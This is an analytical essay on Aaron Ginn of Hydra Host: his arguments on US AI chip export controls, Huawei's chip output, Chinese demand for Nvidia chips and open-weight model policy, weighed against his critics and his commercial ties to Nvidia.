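But Hydra can't do well for long if the GPU owners it works with don't. It has to pay for engineers and round-the-clock support out of its share, and owners who are losing money won't buy more servers through it. Many of them have borrowed against their GPUs. Hydra advertises that its financing partners use live usage data from Brokkr to decide on loans. Those data help, but they come from a boom and can't show how much demand would remain in a bust.

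Deschapell thinks the industry's structure will change in Hydra's favour. He compares cloud computing to chipmaking, where Nvidia, which only designs chips, and TSMC, which only manufactures them, outgrew Intel, which did both. "The old model was vertical: one company does everything. That doesn't work anymore," he told Refresh Miami. So far the spending points the other way. CNAS reports that Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle planned to invest almost $700 billion in 2026, most of it in AI infrastructure. Companies with their own data centers, software and customers don't need Hydra to find renters, and in a glut they could afford to cut prices below what an independent owner needs to repay a loan.

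## Ginn's writing on AI chips, exports and open models

Hydra's move into GPUs gave Ginn a business reason to follow export policy, which he discussed publicly before he wrote about it. In Upstream's *Aaron Ginn on the Moral Idea Maze, the GPU Revolution*, a podcast episode from 2024 or earlier, he talked about the supply of GPUs and their place in foreign policy. He was making his main argument by April 2025, when he appeared on the talk show TBPN. According to TBPN Digest, he said that China was less than 12 months behind the United States in AI chips. He argued that with so small a lead, export controls would barely slow China and would give other markets to Huawei, the Chinese telecoms and chip company, which could offer chips 80 percent as good with no risk that Washington would cut off the supply.

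A month later, TBPN Digest's *Aaron Ginn on Nvidia GPU exports, the AI Belt and Road* (2025) described him as advising the Trump administration on GPU exports. His Wall Street Journal and Fox News bylines don't mention such a role. Neither does his 2026 RAISE Summit speaker biography, which lists his other policy credentials and would probably include a formal post. The TBPN Digest summary also says he had been pushing officials to scrap the existing chip rules, so he may have given informal advice.

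### Chips for allies and penalties for Huawei's customers

More than any other rule, Ginn wanted to scrap the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025. It sorted countries into three tiers. Close allies could buy advanced chips almost freely, countries under an American arms embargo, including China and Russia, could buy none, and most of the world faced caps. According to *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, a summary by the law firm Jenner & Block, those caps could rise if a supplier met security and reporting standards or a government reached an agreement with Washington.

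The caps covered friendly countries because cloud companies build where power is cheap and governments offer incentives. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, warned that such places may not be reliably aligned with the United States and may be hard to insulate from Beijing. Ginn complained that the rule lumped Portugal and Switzerland in with Yemen and Ukraine. The middle tier was crude, but he did not mention that there were ways to raise a cap.

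The Trump administration rescinded the rule on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply. According to Feith's (2026) Senate testimony, *AI and the American Dream*, the Biden administration had folded an older ban on sales to Chinese companies' foreign branches into the rule, so a Chinese subsidiary in Malaysia could apparently buy Nvidia's best chips once Commerce stopped enforcing it. Feith is a fellow of the Hudson Institute, a think tank that favours tighter controls. Commerce did not clarify that sales to such subsidiaries needed a licence until 31 May 2026.

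Ginn defended the new policy in *The Case for Exporting American AI*, which the Journal published on 28 May 2025. Trump had just agreed to sell AI chips to Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, which promised to invest over $1 trillion in the United States. Critics said the deals could give China a back door to American chips, and Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman, wanted the data center jobs in Pennsylvania or Ohio. Ginn replied that the United States could no longer control who got computing power, so it should influence what technology they built on. He proposed tariffs on Chinese GPUs, a global registry of firms using Huawei's AI equipment, and a requirement that American data run on American chips. He also wrote that firms that chose Huawei over Nvidia should be "flagged or blacklisted".

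These penalties fit badly with the rest of the article. Ginn wrote that "bureaucracy can't outrun the future", but a registry would require American officials to find out which chips foreign data centers were running. Export controls require much the same kind of investigation. A blacklist could also backfire, since a blacklisted company that used both Huawei and Nvidia chips would have little reason to keep buying from Nvidia.

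The tariff proposal is easier to reconcile with his other writing. Three weeks later, in the Fox News article *US needs a new Monroe Doctrine*, Ginn (2025) complained that tariffs distort incentives, punish allies and raise the cost of materials that American factories need, but he objected mainly to blanket tariffs and tariffs on friends, and said tariffs should hamper adversaries. A tariff on Chinese GPUs is consistent with that position, though it would probably have had little effect because Huawei's likely customers are outside the United States.

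In the Fox article, Ginn also extended his argument from chips to industry. He wanted to flood friendly countries with American hardware, move lower-margin manufacturing from China to Latin America, and give Japan, South Korea and Taiwan open access to American technology. In July, he extended the argument to electricity and minerals in *The Compute Cold War* (2025), an essay for RealClearDefense. He wrote that China could generate 2.5 times as much power as the United States and held nearly half of the world's rare earth reserves. He also warned that the sales force that had sold Huawei's 5G equipment around the world was now selling its AI chips. He wrote that "distribution can often outperform a better product", nearly the same conclusion he had drawn about startups in 2012.

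### CUDA and the case for selling to China

In *Don't Surrender China's AI Market*, published in the Journal on 17 July 2025, Ginn (2025) defended Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, against two senators who had criticised him for courting Chinese customers. The chip at issue was the H20, which Nvidia had designed with reduced performance to comply with American limits. The Commerce Department blocked its sale to China in April and reversed itself in July. Ginn wrote that selling chips to China "locks China into ours", meaning the American AI ecosystem.

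His argument rests on CUDA, Nvidia's software platform for programming its GPUs. Developers who use CUDA rely on Nvidia's programming tools and on code libraries tuned to its chips. To move to Huawei, they have to adapt their code to a different platform, CANN, then test it and make it run fast again. The more code a company has, the more work it takes to switch. Ginn compared Nvidia's hardware to a PlayStation, which is worth little without games and doesn't turn its buyer into Sony. He argues that every Chinese programmer who writes for Nvidia's chips adds to the American platform instead of Huawei's.

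He argued in *The Compute Cold War* that this advantage was shrinking, writing that Huawei's platform had grown from 400,000 developers in 2021 to 3.3 million in March 2025, against more than five million for American GPUs. He blamed export controls for the growth. They probably contributed, but Huawei had wanted its own platform since the US government cut it off from American technology in 2019, and the totals don't show how much of the growth came from each cause.

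In *Giving China Chips Derails Trump Decoupling*, published in The Wall Street Journal, Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute replied that Ginn had the direction of dependence backwards. He wrote that American companies in telecommunications, cranes and self-driving cars have accused Chinese firms of stealing their technology, and that the Chinese firms then sold it abroad below market price and the United States ended up relying on them. His argument is a good reason to doubt that trade alone keeps China dependent. It is a weaker warning about copying, because a buyer who takes a chip apart still needs extremely advanced factories to make another.

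Craig Singleton, a former diplomat now at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, addressed CUDA in *China Won't Get Addicted to America's Chips* (2025). He argued that official sales would replace a small supply of smuggled chips with stable systems and vendor support, that Chinese engineers would learn from them, and that Beijing could shut Nvidia out once it was ready. Just Security, a law and policy journal, adds that Huawei is investing in technology to make CUDA work with other companies' chips. If that succeeds, Chinese developers could keep their code and stop using Nvidia's chips.

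Lock-in also works only if the customer accepts it. Ginn himself had described the danger of such dependence in 2012, using the example of video apps that relied on Facebook. After the H20 ban, China had good reason to think it was in the same position as those apps.

### Whether the controls failed

Ginn's next Journal article, "China's Z.ai and America's Self-Defeating AI Strategy", appeared on 6 August. The Chinese company Z.ai had just released a strong model, GLM-4.5, which Ginn took as evidence that the export controls had failed. Matt Pottinger, who was deputy national security adviser in the first Trump administration, and Liza Tobin replied in the Journal with *Scrapping AI Export Controls Is Self-Defeating* (2025), which the Center for a New American Security republished. They called the controls a "speed bump" that was never meant to be a wall. They also noted that the founder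 of DeepSeek, another leading Chinese AI company, had called the chip controls his company's biggest constraint.

Ginn responded in a letter to the Journal that Z.ai had relied on chips more advanced than the H20 and that DeepSeek had kept releasing models. Neither point refutes the claim that the controls slowed China. If Z.ai needed better American chips than the rules allowed, chips were getting past the controls, but access to them still mattered. To refute the claim, Ginn would have needed an estimate of what Chinese companies could have done with all the chips they wanted.

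He was right that the leaks were large. Feith cites an independent estimate that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million Nvidia H100s into China by the end of 2025. The middle figure, about 660,000, would be roughly a third of China's total computing power, which is hard to reconcile with Singleton's description of small, irregular lots. Even so, Brookings' *Ball game's over* (2026), a commentary critical of the controls, attributes the gap of some months between Chinese and American models to China's shortage of computing power. Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, has kept improving, and by July 2026 it had a model that rivalled leading American systems at finding security bugs. UnHerd (2026) noted, though, that Chinese models still lagged in broader abilities such as working autonomously. The controls seem to have delayed China's progress by months but not stopped it.

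Ginn moved closer to his critics on controls over chipmaking equipment. In May he had written that regulating access to it wouldn't work. By mid-August, according to TBPN Digest's *Nvidia H20 export debate* (2025), he was saying the real risk lay in lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, and in chip-design software. He approved of restricting China's ability to make chips while leaving it free to buy them. Feith, who disagrees with him about chip sales, also thinks chipmaking equipment may be the most important export-control issue.

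### How many chips Huawei can make

Much of Ginn's case depends on Huawei's output. If Huawei can soon supply China and the rest of the world, refusing to sell mainly makes Nvidia lose customers. Otherwise, it leaves Chinese companies with less computing power.

In *The Compute Cold War*, Ginn expected Huawei to ship nearly a million of its Ascend AI chips in 2025. His footnote cites a report of a forecast by the bank Mizuho that put sales of the main Ascend series at over 700,000. Rush Doshi and Chris McGuire replied in a letter to the Journal on 2 September, giving a figure of 200,000. The House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) traces that number to the Commerce Department, which projected that Huawei could make at most 200,000 Ascend chips domestically that year. In October, Ginn wrote in RealClearMarkets' *The Soaring Cost of America's Failed Export Strategy* (2025) that Huawei would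 ship more than 800,000 chips in 2025 and produce 5 million a year by 2026.

McGuire acknowledged in ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment* that the number for 2025 is uncertain. Huawei had also obtained chips illegally from Taiwan, so it could ship more than it made at home. This may explain some of the gap between the estimates, although Ginn said his July figure excluded those chips.

Counting chips also makes Huawei look stronger than it is, because each of its chips is much weaker than Nvidia's best. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, McGuire calculated that even if Huawei made 800,000 chips in 2025, it would produce only about 5 percent as much computing power as Nvidia. At two million chips in 2026, that figure would fall to 4 percent, because Nvidia's output was growing faster.

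Ginn's forecast for 2026 looks less accurate. Feith told the Senate that Huawei would probably produce the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips, against about 6.9 million for the United States. He also said that Nvidia's leading chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best. Those figures imply very roughly 300,000 to 1.3 million Huawei chips. Final output could be higher, but it would have to be about four times the top of that range to match Ginn's forecast of 5 million.

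### What China did when it could buy

Washington then adopted a policy close to Ginn's proposal. In the summer of 2025 it again approved sales of the H20 to China, in return for 15 percent of the revenue, and in December Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the much stronger H200. The H200 belongs to Nvidia's previous generation of chips, but the Institute for Progress, a think tank, found that 18 of the world's 20 most powerful publicly documented GPU clusters still relied mainly on that generation. Ginn supported the sales. According to TBPN Digest, he predicted that if Chinese companies could buy Nvidia's chips freely, the Communist Party would find it harder to justify politically making them use Huawei's.

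The Chinese government made Chinese companies do without Nvidia's chips anyway. According to Brookings, officials told companies not to buy the H20, citing security concerns, and Nvidia stopped making it. By mid-May 2026, Nvidia had not sold a single H200 to a Chinese company, although the US government had approved ten buyers.

Pottinger, Tobin and Singleton had predicted China's refusal much better than Ginn. But it also supports his July 2025 claim that restrictions and mistrust of American trade policy had created Huawei's early market. Brookings thinks the H20 ban taught Chinese officials that Washington would keep changing the rules. A trial that began after the ban can't show what China would have done if the United States had sold to it steadily.

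China might well have chosen self-reliance anyway. Brookings compares chips to payment cards. Chinese authorities kept Visa and Mastercard out of the domestic market for years, accepting worse service while the local network, UnionPay, caught up.

Chinese companies still want Nvidia's chips. International Business Times' *Chinese AI Firms Rush to Secure Nvidia Computing Power Overseas* (2026) reported in November that they were trying to secure Nvidia computing power in other countries' data centers. This demand is the best evidence for Ginn's view that developers prefer the American platform, though the companies may simply want the fastest chips. Days later, according to International Business Times' *US Moves To Block China's Remote Access To Nvidia Chips* (2026), the Commerce Department moved to restrict this access with new controls on advanced chips for overseas data centers that serve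 Chinese companies, and extra licensing requirements for Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil.

### Open-weight models

Ginn had argued since April 2025 that China was winning in open models. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download and run. In the summer of 2026, after the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, the White House and Congress considered proposals to ban or severely limit such models, according to Washington Examiner's *China blows past America on AI* (2026). Hydra Host, Nvidia, Google and OpenAI were among the many companies that signed Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter of 24 July opposing a ban. Fortune's *Has the AI race shifted from U.S. vs China* (2026) attributes the letter to Huang and notes that Anthropic had not signed.

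Ginn made his own case two weeks later in *America can't afford to restrict open-source AI models* (2026), published in the Washington Examiner. He wrote that governments and companies increasingly want "sovereign AI", meaning systems that run on local equipment, keep data at home and go on working if the connection fails. He argued that only open models meet those needs. As in the CUDA argument, the choice of software would lead customers to the hardware. If Washington made American open models hard to release, other countries would use Chinese models, then Chinese tools and eventually Chinese chips.

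He opposed requiring Americans to get federal permission before publishing model weights and making developers indefinitely liable for what unknown third parties build. He accepted rules that would make companies disclose serious security incidents, protect intellectual property and prevent "rogue deployments in restricted countries". He also wanted public money for independent cybersecurity research.

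The rule on rogue deployments would be very hard to enforce, because a government can stop a shipment of chips but can't easily stop someone in a restricted country from downloading a file that is free to everyone else. The July letter acknowledges that released weights are beyond the developer's control and that modified versions are difficult to trace. Ginn doesn't address this in his article. The problem is most serious for models that could help someone carry out a large attack, because a report after the incident would come too late. Testing before release would catch some of those dangers, but he doesn't say whether he would accept testing without a licensing requirement.

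His point about Chinese competition is stronger. Restricting American models does little for safety if equally capable Chinese ones remain available to everyone. But China may not keep them available. Hsu writes in *China's AI Has a Winning Formula. America, Don't Panic* that Chinese authorities have reportedly met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to some of their AI. Beijing couldn't recall models that people have already downloaded, but countries that depend on new Chinese releases could lose access to them.

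### Ginn's commercial interest

The Journal identified Ginn in his bylines as chief executive of Hydra Host, a "venture-backed AI data-center services and management company". It did not mention that Hydra earned money from renting out Nvidia's chips, or how closely the two companies worked together. Two weeks before the Journal published his defence of the Gulf deals, Ginn told TBPN that Hydra was involved in about a dozen sovereign AI projects abroad and that Nvidia sent it customers. Nvidia named Hydra an official cloud partner in June 2025, five weeks before he defended Huang in the Journal. A fuller disclosure would have served readers of both articles better.

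On 15 August 2025, Nvidia shared Ginn's work on X, writing that the H20 export controls "didn't slow China" and that he "gets it right". Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia says H20 export controls didn't stop China's AI progress* calls the work an op-ed, but the passage it quotes comes from Ginn's letter replying to Pottinger and Tobin. Nvidia joined Hydra's funding round in June 2026.

None of this shows that Nvidia paid for his opinions or asked for them. Companies routinely share articles that agree with them, and he had been making the argument since at least April. But he did stand to gain if the government took his advice, though some of his proposals would help Hydra more than others. More chips for allied countries could mean more data centers that need Brokkr. Open-weight models give the inference platforms that rent from Hydra something to run. Sales to China mostly help Nvidia, and during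 a shortage they could leave fewer chips for Hydra's partners. His support for those sales is therefore the hardest to explain by Hydra's direct interest, although Hydra still had a reason to stay on good terms with Nvidia.

Ginn's business interest matters most when readers have to take his word for a claim. In May 2025 he said that Huawei's chips, packaged with Chinese models, were already appearing at data centers Hydra worked with in Europe and the Gulf. He was in a good position to know, but he named no data centers and gave no numbers.
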